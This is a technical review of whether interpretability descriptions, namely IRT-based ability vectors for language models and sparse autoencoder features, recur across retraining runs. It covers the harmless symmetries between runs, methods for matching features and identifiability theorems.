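# Do learned descriptions of AI systems survive retraining? Stability as a test for interpretability

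## Learned descriptions of AI systems and what retraining tests

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained AI system has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Much of its evidence consists of latent descriptions, which are sets of numbers or directions that a second, usually smaller, model learns from data about the system and that researchers then interpret as describing it. These quantities are called latent because nobody observes them directly. Examples include a language model's ability at algebra and a direction inside its network that seems to represent legal citations.

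Learning such a description involves chance because training starts from random weights. A number called the seed fixes the random choices. With a different seed, the same method often learns a different description from the same data, though it should learn the same one. In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an existing method called IRTNet three times. IRTNet learns a list of up to 1,024 numbers for each language model, and they used these lists to choose which of 3,811 language models should answer each of 1,905 unseen test questions. The chosen model was right 63.08% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point between trainings, so the three trainings were about equally good for this task. But the learned numbers had a mean correlation of 0.00 when compared across trainings, coordinate by coordinate.

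These differences are harmless if the runs learned the same structure but expressed it in different coordinates, much as two maps of a city can use different grids and still give the same distances. They are worrying if the data did not fully determine the description and chance settled the rest in each run. Stability is the agreement that remains between independent runs after researchers remove the harmless differences.

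Stability concerns whether a description recurs, which is separate from whether it is true of the system or useful. The IRTNet figures already show that a description can be useful without recurring in raw form. Truth matters most of the three. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, recall the hope that researchers could list every feature in a network and then check a safety property, such as that the model will never lie. They point out that this hope seems to assume a single correct way of dividing the network into features.

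### Ability vectors

A benchmark run produces a table with one row for each language model, one column for each test question (an "item"), and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists use for exams such as the SAT, accounts for such a table with a few hidden quantities per test-taker and per item. In the multidimensional version that Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, applied to language models, the probability of a correct answer is

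P(correct) = sigmoid(a·θ − b)

Here θ is the language model's ability vector, a list of d numbers. Each item has a vector a of the same length, which sets how much each ability counts towards answering that item. The product a·θ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The number b acts as the item's difficulty, so a higher b lowers every model's chance of success. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88. If θ = (2, 0), a = (1, 0) and b = 1, then a·θ − b = 1, which gives the model a 73% chance of success.

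The fitting procedure estimates θ, a and b together by searching for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. The abilities affect those probabilities only through the product a·θ, so if a matching change to a cancels a change to θ, the fit stays the same. This ambiguity causes most of the problems with ability vectors.

Variants differ mainly in how many numbers describe each item and where those numbers come from. Maia Polo and colleagues used at most 16 numbers per item. IRTNet uses far more and computes them from the text of the question, so it can make predictions about questions that no language model has yet answered.

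### Sparse autoencoders

The other main kind of description concerns the inside of one network. As a language model processes text, each layer holds a long list of numbers, the activation vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites the activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It works in two steps:

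encoder: z = S(Ex + e)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

The matrix E has one row for each dictionary entry, and e holds one bias per entry. S is the sparsity rule, which sets most entries of z to zero and leaves none of them negative. The matrix D has one column per entry, which is that entry's direction, and c is a constant offset. If only entries 5 and 90 are active, at strengths 3 and 0.5, then the reconstruction x̂ is three times direction 5 plus half of direction 90, plus c. A feature is one entry of the dictionary, its direction together with its activation on each input. (Some papers call this a latent.)

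Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity in z, and some designs leave it out because their sparsity rule already limits that activity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained several current designs. The plain one sets negative values to zero (ReLU) and penalises the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty). TopK keeps the k largest activations and discards the rest, BatchTopK does the same across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. In their main experiment, on the small language model GPT-2, 64 of 16,384 features could be active on any one token.

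Because the dictionary holds many more directions than the activation vector has coordinates, infinitely many dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity, according to *PhysSAE* (2026). Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the differences between runs to training. The loss has many local optima, low points from which small adjustments bring no improvement, and different starting weights can lead to different ones. Both explanations could be true, but they would call for different remedies, since better optimisation helps only if there is one best dictionary to find. Several mathematical results give conditions under which there is one.

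### What a researcher can change

People use "retraining" for three experiments, and the same disagreement between runs means something different in each.

Refitting changes only the seed of the describing tool. Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order, so any disagreement had to come from the starting weights. Changing the seed matters because a shared seed can produce agreement by itself. They mention earlier work that matched SAE features between adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, with encouraging results. That work used a public collection of SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose learned from the team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in it had started from the same seed. They think the encouraging results probably depended on that.

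A researcher can also change the data behind the description while keeping the AI system the same. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a frozen language model's activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For ability vectors, the data are the table of answers, which a researcher can change by using other questions or other language models. Such a change can remove the data behind part of a description without leaving a visible gap. Arda and colleagues' own method scores language models on 100 named skills. When they withheld two of their five benchmarks from its training, 15 skills had no training questions left, but the method still had a number for each. A disagreement in this kind of experiment is harder to interpret than one between seeds, since it may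 come from a smaller sample or from a real difference in what the data cover.

The third experiment retrains or alters the AI system and then learns a new description of it. Because the system has changed, the new description may differ from the old one and still be correct. *PhysSAE* handles this with a nested design. It studies physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation. For each equation, it trains several networks from different seeds, then trains three SAEs on each network. The spread among the three SAEs on one network shows how much the tool varies when the network is fixed, and only a difference between networks that exceeds this spread is evidence about the networks. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) includes the same kind of baseline in a study of language models that have had a share of their weights removed.

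### Harmless differences

A difference between two descriptions is harmless if it leaves every prediction of the fitted model the same. For ability vectors, the most important harmless difference is rotation.

At face value, the language model with θ = (2, 0) from the earlier example is strong in the first skill and weak in the second. If we rotate the coordinate system by 45 degrees, its vector becomes (1.41, 1.41), which at face value describes a model equally strong in both. The item's vector a = (1, 0) also rotates, to (0.71, 0.71). The product a·θ was 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2 before the rotation. Afterwards it is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41, which is again 2. With b = 1, the predicted chance of success is 73% either way. The predictions for every other language model and item also stay the same, so no test result could favour one version over the other.

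Rotation can also change comparisons between language models. A second model with θ = (0, 2) moves to (−1.41, 1.41). The two models' second coordinates were 0 and 2 before the rotation, and both are 1.41 after it. A rotation preserves the length of each vector and the angle between any two. The claim "This model is weak in skill two" depends on the choice of axis, and the fit gives no basis for preferring that axis to any other.

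Several other changes are harmless as well, and the list is not the same for ability vectors and for SAEs.

| Change | Ability vectors | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| New order | Harmless if θ and a get the same new order | Harmless if each feature's encoder row and decoder column move together |
| Flipped sign | Harmless if the same coordinate flips in θ and a | Changes the model: activations cannot be negative |
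| New scale | Harmless if θ doubles and a halves | Harmless in a plain ReLU encoder and decoder if the activation doubles and the direction halves |
| Shift | Harmless if b absorbs it | Changes the model: zeros would stop being zeros |
| Rotation | Harmless if θ and a turn together | Changes the model: it mixes features and spoils the sparsity |

Shifts undermine any reading of an ability score as an absolute value. Adding 1 to both abilities of every language model changes nothing observable if each item's b also rises by the sum of the entries in its a. This is why *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) fixes the location and scale of its ability scores by convention.

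Psychometricians also have long-standing conventions for fixing the scale and rotation. In *Accelerating L1-penalized expectation maximization algorithm for latent variable selection*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2023) fix the scale by setting the variance of every ability to one, and fix the rotation by tying each of the first few items to a single ability. Other analysts choose a rotation after fitting the model. *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* describes the standard practice of looking for the rotation that makes the result easiest to read, which leaves the modelled probabilities unchanged. This is fine as long as everyone remembers that the analyst chose the axes. Shang, Xu and colleagues warn that in some applications, different rotation techniques give very different or even conflicting accounts of which items measure which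 trait.

The most common harmless differences between SAEs are in the order and scale of their features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) introduces both differences into a copy of an SAE to test a procedure for comparing SAEs trained on image models. Li shuffled the copy's features, divided each decoder direction by a positive number, and multiplied the matching encoder row and bias by the same number. Each feature still adds exactly what it did before to the SAE's output, so a sound procedure must recover the shuffle and report perfect agreement. Most training recipes prevent differences in scale by keeping every decoder direction at length one.

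SAEs have an advantage when it comes to rotation. Suppose an SAE with two features encodes an input as z = (2, 0), with one feature active. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), which makes both features active and raises the L1 penalty from 2 to 2.83. The same rotation turns (0, 2) into (−1.41, 1.41), whose negative entry the encoder cannot produce. Sparsity therefore favors particular axes, which is the main formal reason to hope that a single SAE feature means something by itself.

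The dictionary may not be unique. Two SAEs can reach the same loss even when no harmless change turns one into the other. In that case, they break the same activation vector into different parts, and no realignment will remove the difference.

### Comparing two dictionaries

Suppose a first training run gives three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a second run gives (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The usual measure of likeness between two directions is cosine similarity, their product divided by their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The similarities are:

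| | Run 2, feature 1 | Run 2, feature 2 | Run 2, feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 1, feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Run 1, feature 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Comparing feature 1 with feature 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3 gives similarities of 0, 0 and 0.6, an average of 0.2, which makes the runs look unrelated. Reordering the second run's features as 2, 3, 1 raises the similarities to 1, 0.8 and 1, an average of 0.93. The original order was arbitrary, so the second average is the better measure of how similar the runs are. Searching for the right reordering is called matching.

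The simplest kind, nearest-neighbour matching, takes the highest value in each row. The average of these values over all features is called the mean maximum cosine. This method can match several features to the same partner. For example, a third run might have directions (0.71, 0.71, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). Its first feature is a blend of the first run's features 1 and 2, and is the nearest neighbour of both, at a cosine of 0.71. The method therefore counts all three original features as having recurred, although the third run has no separate counterparts for features 1 and 2.

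One-to-one matching chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity in which every feature is used exactly once, so no two features share a partner. Three features allow only six pairings, but the number grows rapidly with dictionary size, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying them all. In the example, it pairs the blend with feature 2 and leaves feature 1 with a partner at 0.6 similarity. *Position* (2025), which argues for making consistency a standard test of SAEs, proposes summarizing a pair of runs with a single score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, which approaches 1 as the two dictionaries converge.

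The choice between the two methods has mattered less on real SAEs than the example suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues used nearest neighbours, then repeated the analysis with one-to-one matching. Features matched by both methods made up 97.8% of those matched by either. Paulo and Belrose, who prefer one-to-one matching on principle, also found that the choice barely changed the share of recurring features.

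The threshold matters more, because one-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, however poor. Researchers usually count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also match the runs twice, once by decoder directions and once by encoder rows, and call a feature shared only if both matchings choose the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. By that definition, 42% of features recurred between their first two SAEs, which they trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. They had some reason to choose 0.7, since their pairs fell into two groups, with an average similarity of 0.72 where the two matchings agreed and 0.33 where they did not.

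Other SAEs may not fall into the same clumps. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 66.6% of the features in one 5-million-token SAE, but only 2.2% also passed the 0.7 test. Some of their examples support using the stricter test. In another of their SAEs, one matched pair of middling similarity joined a feature that an automatic labeller described as medical vocabulary to one that it described as mathematical expressions and code. Still, the gap is so wide that a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule. *PhysSAE* sensibly reports the share at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

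A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is also not especially demanding. Two directions can be about 46 degrees apart and still count as the same feature. Unrelated directions are rarely that close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a similarity of 0.7 is good evidence that two features are related, but rather weak evidence that they are the same.

Cosine similarity also measures only direction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses its absolute value, so two features pushing the network in opposite directions would count as a perfect match. More seriously, cosine similarity does not depend on when a feature is active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare it with activation similarity, a score that is high when two features are active on the same inputs in the same proportions.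 They prove that neither score constrains the other. Even when both SAEs reconstruct their inputs exactly, two features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never be active together, or point at right angles and always be active together.

Feature splitting can cause this. Say one run has a feature for dates, and another has one feature for dates before 1900 and one for later dates, all with the same direction. The cosine similarity between any two of the three is 1. The two narrower features are never active on the same input, so their activation similarity with each other is 0. If they carry equal shares of the original's activity, each has an activation similarity of 0.71 with the original. One-to-one matching will pair the original with one of them, so the other must be matched with a different feature. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this by letting one feature's weight spread over several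 counterparts.

Li gives a formula for how much direction alone can settle. Take what each of two matched features adds to the activation vectors over many inputs, and measure the squared difference between the two contributions relative to the squared size of the first. With decoder directions of length one, it comes to

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the ratio of the two features' overall activation strengths. The error is near zero only if all three are near one, and the decoder cosine is just one of them. Even with perfectly matching activations (r = ρ = 1), a cosine of 0.7 leaves an error of 0.6. Li's own limit for treating two contributions as nearly the same is 0.25, which in that ideal case requires a cosine of 0.875.

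Cosine matching still has uses, and may well be enough for ranking training methods. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched dictionaries by direction and then by each feature's average activation on 50,000 images, and both approaches ranked the training methods in the same order. Whether two particular features are the same is a harder question that can't be settled from a ranking.

Cosine similarity can compare features from two SAEs only if both were trained on the same layer of the same network. Separately trained networks have no common coordinate system, so the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other means nothing. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore pairs features from different language models by how their activations correlate, and uses cosine similarity as an alternative when both SAEs come from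 one model.

### Comparing two sets of ability vectors

Ability vectors come as a matrix, with a row for each language model and a column for each coordinate. Arda and colleagues correlate the matrices from two runs in several ways, because some ways make the method look better than it is. One way is to correlate all the entries of one matrix with the matching entries of the other. Another is to correlate each language model's row in one run with its row in the other. If every language model scores near 0.9 on the first skill and near 0.2 on the second in both runs, both correlations will be high even if the two runs rank the language models in completely different orders on each skill.

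Per-dimension correlation avoids this. It measures, one coordinate at a time, whether the language models with high values in the first run also have high values in the second. Shifts and changes of scale do not affect it, but reordering, sign flips and rotation can. If the language models are spread evenly in all directions, rotating a two-dimensional description by 45 degrees lowers the correlation on each coordinate from 1 to 0.71, and rotating it by 90 degrees lowers it to 0, though neither rotation changes any prediction. IRTNet's correlation of 0.00 is therefore not yet evidence against it, because such a rotation could have produced the same value.

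Procrustes alignment tests whether the two runs differ only by a rotation or reflection. Given the two ability matrices Θ₁ and Θ₂, it finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises the squared difference ‖Θ₁ − Θ₂R‖², and R has an exact formula. Reordering coordinates and flipping their signs are special cases of R, so the procedure handles them too. A fuller version first centres both matrices and brings them to a common scale. If the runs differed only by a rotation, the per-dimension correlation after alignment would be 1. For IRTNet, alignment raised the correlation, but it remained far below 1.

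The procedure can err in both directions. It may remove too little, because rotations are not the only way to mix coordinates. If we replace the first ability with the sum of both abilities and subtract each item's first weight from its second, the product a·θ is unchanged. But the ability vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), which were at right angles, become (2, 0) and (2, 2), which are 45 degrees apart. No rotation can undo this, because rotations preserve angles. In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) show that the data fix the parameters of their multidimensional model of language-model performance only up to a linear transformation. In the version that estimates each question's numbers freely, two constraints, one centring the item vectors and one balancing them against the ability vectors, reduce the possible transformations to rotations and reflections. Procrustes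 alignment is the right tool for a model fitted under those constraints, but without them it can make a mere change of coordinates look like instability.

Alignment can also remove real differences between matrices. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions has 523,776 free angles, so fitting one will produce some agreement even between unrelated matrices. A correlation measured after alignment therefore needs to be compared with the correlation between unrelated matrices aligned the same way. Interpreting it also requires first establishing which transformations the model's equations and constraints leave free.

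## Mathematical proofs of when a description is unique

Before a model is trained, mathematicians can often work out which transformations it leaves free. They assume unlimited data and training that finds the best possible solution, then derive how much the description could still vary between runs. If it can vary only by a stated class of transformations, such as rotations, it is identifiable up to that class.

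Classical statistics uses a stricter definition, under which a parameter is identifiable if different values always produce different predictions. Ability vectors fail this test because of rotation, and neural networks fail it even more easily. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's behaviour. The theorems below therefore concern the representation f(x), the list of numbers a network computes for an input x, and they still allow it to vary in some ways.

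### Agreement with other runs and agreement with the truth

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one.

Statistical identifiability means that training always arrives at the same representation. Take all the settings of a network's weights that minimise its average loss over the data distribution, and let f and f′ be the representations under any two of them. The representation is statistically identifiable up to a class of transformations if, for every such pair, the class contains some h with

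‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε

for every input x, leaving aside inputs of probability zero. The tolerance ε is 0 in the exact theorems and positive in the approximate ones. A smaller class of transformations makes for a stronger claim:

| Freedom that remains | What all runs must share |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Whatever a linear readout can extract |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Also the distances between inputs |
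| Reordering and sign flips | Also the individual coordinates |

Structural identifiability means that training arrives at the right representation. It assumes that a hidden quantity u(x) helped generate the data, and requires every optimal solution f to satisfy ‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε for some h in the class. The idea comes from econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed data.

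A simple regression shows that a description can be unique but inaccurate. Suppose that y is exactly x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits a straight line by least squares. With unlimited data, every run gives y = x − 1/6. The slope and intercept are statistically identifiable, yet the line predicts −1/6 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. Nelson and colleagues, who discuss this kind of misspecified regression in general terms, add that the fit does recover something real, the straight line nearest to the curve.

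Accuracy does imply agreement between runs when the class contains only rotations. If two runs are each within δ of the truth, some rotation brings them within 2δ of each other. So if no rotation brings two runs within 2δ of each other, at least one is more than δ from the truth. Disagreement between runs can therefore count against a description, even though agreement cannot show that it is correct.

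A researcher can test statistical identifiability without knowing u, by training a model twice and comparing the results. A few runs can cast doubt on it but can't prove it, because the definition covers every optimal solution. Testing structural identifiability requires knowing u. Researchers know u for synthetic data, because they chose it, but almost never for a real language model.

### Why equal predictions force a linear relationship

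The central theorem here concerns networks that choose among possible outputs with a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all possible outputs y′. In a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the final layer's vector of M activations, and g(y) is the learned vector for a possible next token y. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers fit this form.

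Their proof is short. Pick one token y0 as a reference and compare the probability of any other token with it. The denominator cancels, which leaves

log p(y | x) − log p(y0 | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0))

Now suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y0))

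for every x and y. Each choice of y gives one equation about f(x). Choose M different tokens, and put their difference vectors g(y) − g(y0) into the columns of a matrix L, with L′ for the second model. The M equations become

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

If both matrices are invertible, then f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. A depends only on the token vectors, so it is the same for every text. Two models with identical predictions therefore have final-layer representations that differ by a single linear map.

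That leaves more freedom than a rotation would. Suppose M = 2, the first model's difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second model's are (1, 1) and (0, 2). If both models give log-ratios of 2 and 2 for one text and 0 and 2 for another, the text vectors in the first model must be (2, 2) and (0, 2), which are 45 degrees apart. In the second model they must be (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. The models make the same predictions, so the predictions do not determine the cosine similarity between the two texts. Ability vectors have the same freedom, as Shang, Tang and He showed for their model.

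The diversity assumption is that L and L′ are invertible, so the token vectors must differ from one another in all M dimensions. This takes at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models meet the assumption easily because they have tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions. An image classifier with ten labels and a 512-dimensional final layer cannot meet it.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) covers the cases where diversity fails or the two models have different numbers of dimensions. If a model has three-dimensional representations and its token differences all have a third coordinate of zero, the third coordinate of f(x) is multiplied by zero in every log-ratio. That coordinate could record the length of the text, or the cube of the length, without changing any prediction. Marconato and colleagues remove the parts that don't affect predictions by projecting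 the space that the token differences span onto the space that the vectors f(x) span, and keeping only the directions that remain. The number of these directions is the model's effective complexity. They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when their effective complexities are equal and invertible linear maps, suitably paired, relate the parts that remain. The representations can differ in any way outside those parts.

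Researchers often train a linear probe, a simple linear readout, to extract a property from a representation, such as whether the text is in English. Suppose a probe on one model's representation of a text reproduces the "yes" and "no" probabilities that the model would give if someone appended the question "Is the text written in English?" If the probe relies only on the parts of the representation that affect predictions, then every model with the same predictions has an equivalent probe. The property therefore holds in all of them or in none, hence the title of their paper. Parallel directions are less robust. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, the two steps in another such model need be parallel only within the parts that affect predictions. Probes are therefore a more reliable way to compare such models than angles measured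 in the full space.

### Nearly equal predictions

No two training runs give exactly equal probabilities, so it matters whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly linear agreement. With the usual measure of closeness they do not. That measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages

Σ p(y | x) log[p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

over inputs, with the sum running over the outputs y. It is zero only when the two models agree. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that it can be as small as we like while no linear map relates the two representations.

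Their construction is easiest to picture with six labels. In the first model, the label vectors are spaced evenly around a circle of radius ρ, and each input has a vector of length one that points at its correct label. The score f(x)·g(y) is ρ for the correct label and ρ/2 for each of its neighbours, so the correct label is about 4.5 times as probable as a neighbour at ρ = 3 and about 8,100 times as probable at ρ = 18. The second model is the same except that two neighbouring labels swap places on the circle, and their inputs move with them. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the same correct answers, so the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. But the input vectors do not depend on ρ, and no linear map takes one arrangement to the other, because a linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite and some pairs that are opposite in the first model are not opposite in the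 second.

When Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, a similarity score that equals 1 when two representations match up to a linear map, never exceeded 0.001.

KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each label by its probability. If a model gives nearly all its probability to "cat", lowering the probability of "dog" from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes the KL divergence. Roeder and colleagues' proof relies on the log-ratios of such probabilities, and gives improbable labels as much weight as the rest. Language models have the same problem, since only a few next tokens are plausible after most texts. The ordinary training loss has this weakness too. If each input has just one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero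 loss even though no linear map relates their representations.

Something similar happens in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses, although the test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18. This shows that equally good models can differ internally. However, the KL divergence between these two models was about 1.1, which is not small, so the result is weaker evidence about models whose predictions almost coincide.

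Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance under which models that are close have representations that are close to linearly related. For each label y, they divide log p(y | x) under each model by that model's own spread, the standard deviation across inputs of log p(y | x) − log p(y0 | x). They then subtract one result from the other and measure how much the difference varies across inputs. A constant difference is harmless because it would still leave the representations linearly related. The distance combines the worst case over labels, the same calculation with inputs and labels exchanged, and two lightly weighted terms that compare the spreads. Because it uses log-probabilities and takes the worst case, improbable labels count as much as probable ones. In the simulated pairs, the distance stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence fell sharply.

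If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the two representations after a suitable linear correction, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. This bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for a two-dimensional representation, and the two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart. For a 768-dimensional representation, the size in the smallest GPT-2, the threshold is about 0.0007. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence about which kind of closeness matters than as a test for language models today.

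### Layers inside the network

All of this concerns the final layer, whose vectors enter the scores linearly. Researchers usually train SAEs on earlier layers, and there a network has far more room to vary. Split it in two, with f computing the layer of interest and r computing the output from that layer. If two networks have the same outputs, then r(f(x)) = r′(f′(x)). Provided that r′ is reversible, the layers are related by

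f′(x) = T(f(x)), where T = r′⁻¹∘r

T applies r and then undoes r′. Nothing so far forces T to be simple, because one network could distort its middle layer and reverse the distortion later.

Nelson and colleagues rule this out by limiting how much r may distort distances. They assume that r is bi-Lipschitz, which means that for any two nearby activation vectors z and z′,

‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖r(z) − r(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖

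With L = 0, distances stay exactly the same. In general, T combines the distortion of two networks, so it changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A known theorem in geometry guarantees that any map which nearly preserves distances lies close to one that preserves them exactly, and in ordinary space those are the rotations, reflections and shifts. The two layers must therefore agree, up to such a transformation, to within

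ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the region that the activations occupy and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

This result is important in principle because it applies to hidden layers and assumes little about the data, but the guarantee it gives is very weak. Nelson and colleagues give c ≈ 18.8 for three dimensions. If the second half of the network distorts distances by 1% (L = 0.01), the permitted error is about 2.7 times the diameter of the whole region, which excludes nothing. The permitted error falls below one diameter only if L is under about 0.0014. The proof also assumes that r never sends two different activation vectors to the same output, so it does not cover networks that discard information after that layer. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distance condition is hard to test, and cite earlier work in which common regularisation methods push networks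 towards meeting it.

They tested the predicted trend on small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. The autoencoders compressed each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers, and an adjustable activation function controlled how strongly the decoder could distort distances. When it could distort them less, pairs of independently trained autoencoders matched more closely after the best rigid alignment. Their reconstructions were still imperfect, so the runs could agree without capturing everything in the data.

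### How independent component analysis fixes the axes

The theorems so far leave a linear map or a rotation undetermined, and either one makes individual coordinates meaningless. Nelson and colleagues propose removing this ambiguity in two steps.

The first step, whitening, transforms each representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of one. If two representations differed by a linear map before whitening, they can differ only by a rotation or reflection afterwards, because any other linear map would change the variances or create correlations.

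The second step is independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as unlike a bell curve as possible. Suppose each of two coordinates is +1 or −1, like independent coin flips. The data then sit on the four corners of a square, and the average fourth power of each coordinate is 1. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate becomes −1.41, 0 or 1.41, with an average fourth power of 2. For a bell curve with the same variance, the average is 3. Mixing independent coordinates generally moves them towards the bell curve, so an algorithm that looks for the value furthest from 3 will recover the original axes, but not their order or signs. If the data have the same bell-curve shape in every direction, they look the same after any rotation, so ICA cannot identify the original axes.

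Nelson and colleagues prove that small errors survive this procedure without growing out of control. If two representations agree to within ε up to a linear map, then after whitening and ICA they agree to within Kε + K′ε² up to order and sign, where K and K′ do not depend on ε. The main condition is that ICA has one clearly best answer. (On pretrained networks, ICA has removed only part of the disagreement.)

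This works even if the components are not truly independent, which helps stability but leaves open whether they match the hidden factors behind the data. In the earlier rotation example, ICA would let every analyst choose the same ability axes, but a rule about the shape of the data would still determine the position of those axes. Nelson and colleagues need much stronger assumptions to conclude that the axes match the hidden factors. The factors must be independent and have distributions that are not bell-shaped, the process that turned them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the model must reconstruct the data perfectly. Nobody can check the first two of these conditions without access to the factors.

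### Unique dictionaries and unique codes

An SAE's dictionary D and its codes z (the feature activations on each input) can both vary between runs. The definition in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires both to recur. A single reordering of the features, with sign flips where the SAE allows negative activations, must bring the two runs' dictionaries close together, and their codes close together on every input.

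The standard tool for proving that codes are unique is the restricted isometry property, which comes from research on recovering signals from few measurements. A dictionary has this property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. In words, the reconstruction must have nearly the same length as the code. Take two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine similarity is 0.8. The code (1, 1) has squared length 2 and gives the vector (1.8, 0.6), with squared length 3.6. The code (1, −1) also has squared length 2, but gives (0.2, −0.6), with squared length 0.4. The ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, so δ is 0.8. For two directions at right angles, δ would be 0.

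If δ is large, a big change in the code may barely change the reconstruction, and if δ reaches 1, it may not change it at all. Now suppose the property holds with δ below 1 for all vectors with at most 2k non-zero entries. If two codes z and z′ each have k active features and give the same reconstruction, then D(z − z′) = 0. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, so (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖² ≤ 0, which is possible only if z = z′.

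Without the property, an activation vector can have more than one code even if the dictionary is perfectly stable. Suppose the dictionary's directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and two features can be active. The activation vector (3, 3) is three times the first direction plus three times the second, but it is also 2.24 times the third plus 2.24 times the fourth. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore reconstruct the input perfectly, at equal sparsity, with no active feature in common. Matching their directions would give a cosine similarity of 1 for every feature and would not detect the difference. An L1 penalty would favor the second code, whose activations add up to 4.47 instead of 6, but a plain TopK SAE has no such penalty.

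Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem based on this kind of example. For any k of at least 2, with enough dimensions and features, they construct a dictionary for which every encoder has an alternative that meets the same sparsity limit and reconstructs just as well. If the reconstructions ever use the ambiguous directions, some alternative activates different features on some input. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. All the directions in their dictionary lie in a k-dimensional space, so it would make a very poor SAE, and the alternative encoder may need negative activations. Experiments are needed to determine how often learned dictionaries have the same defect.

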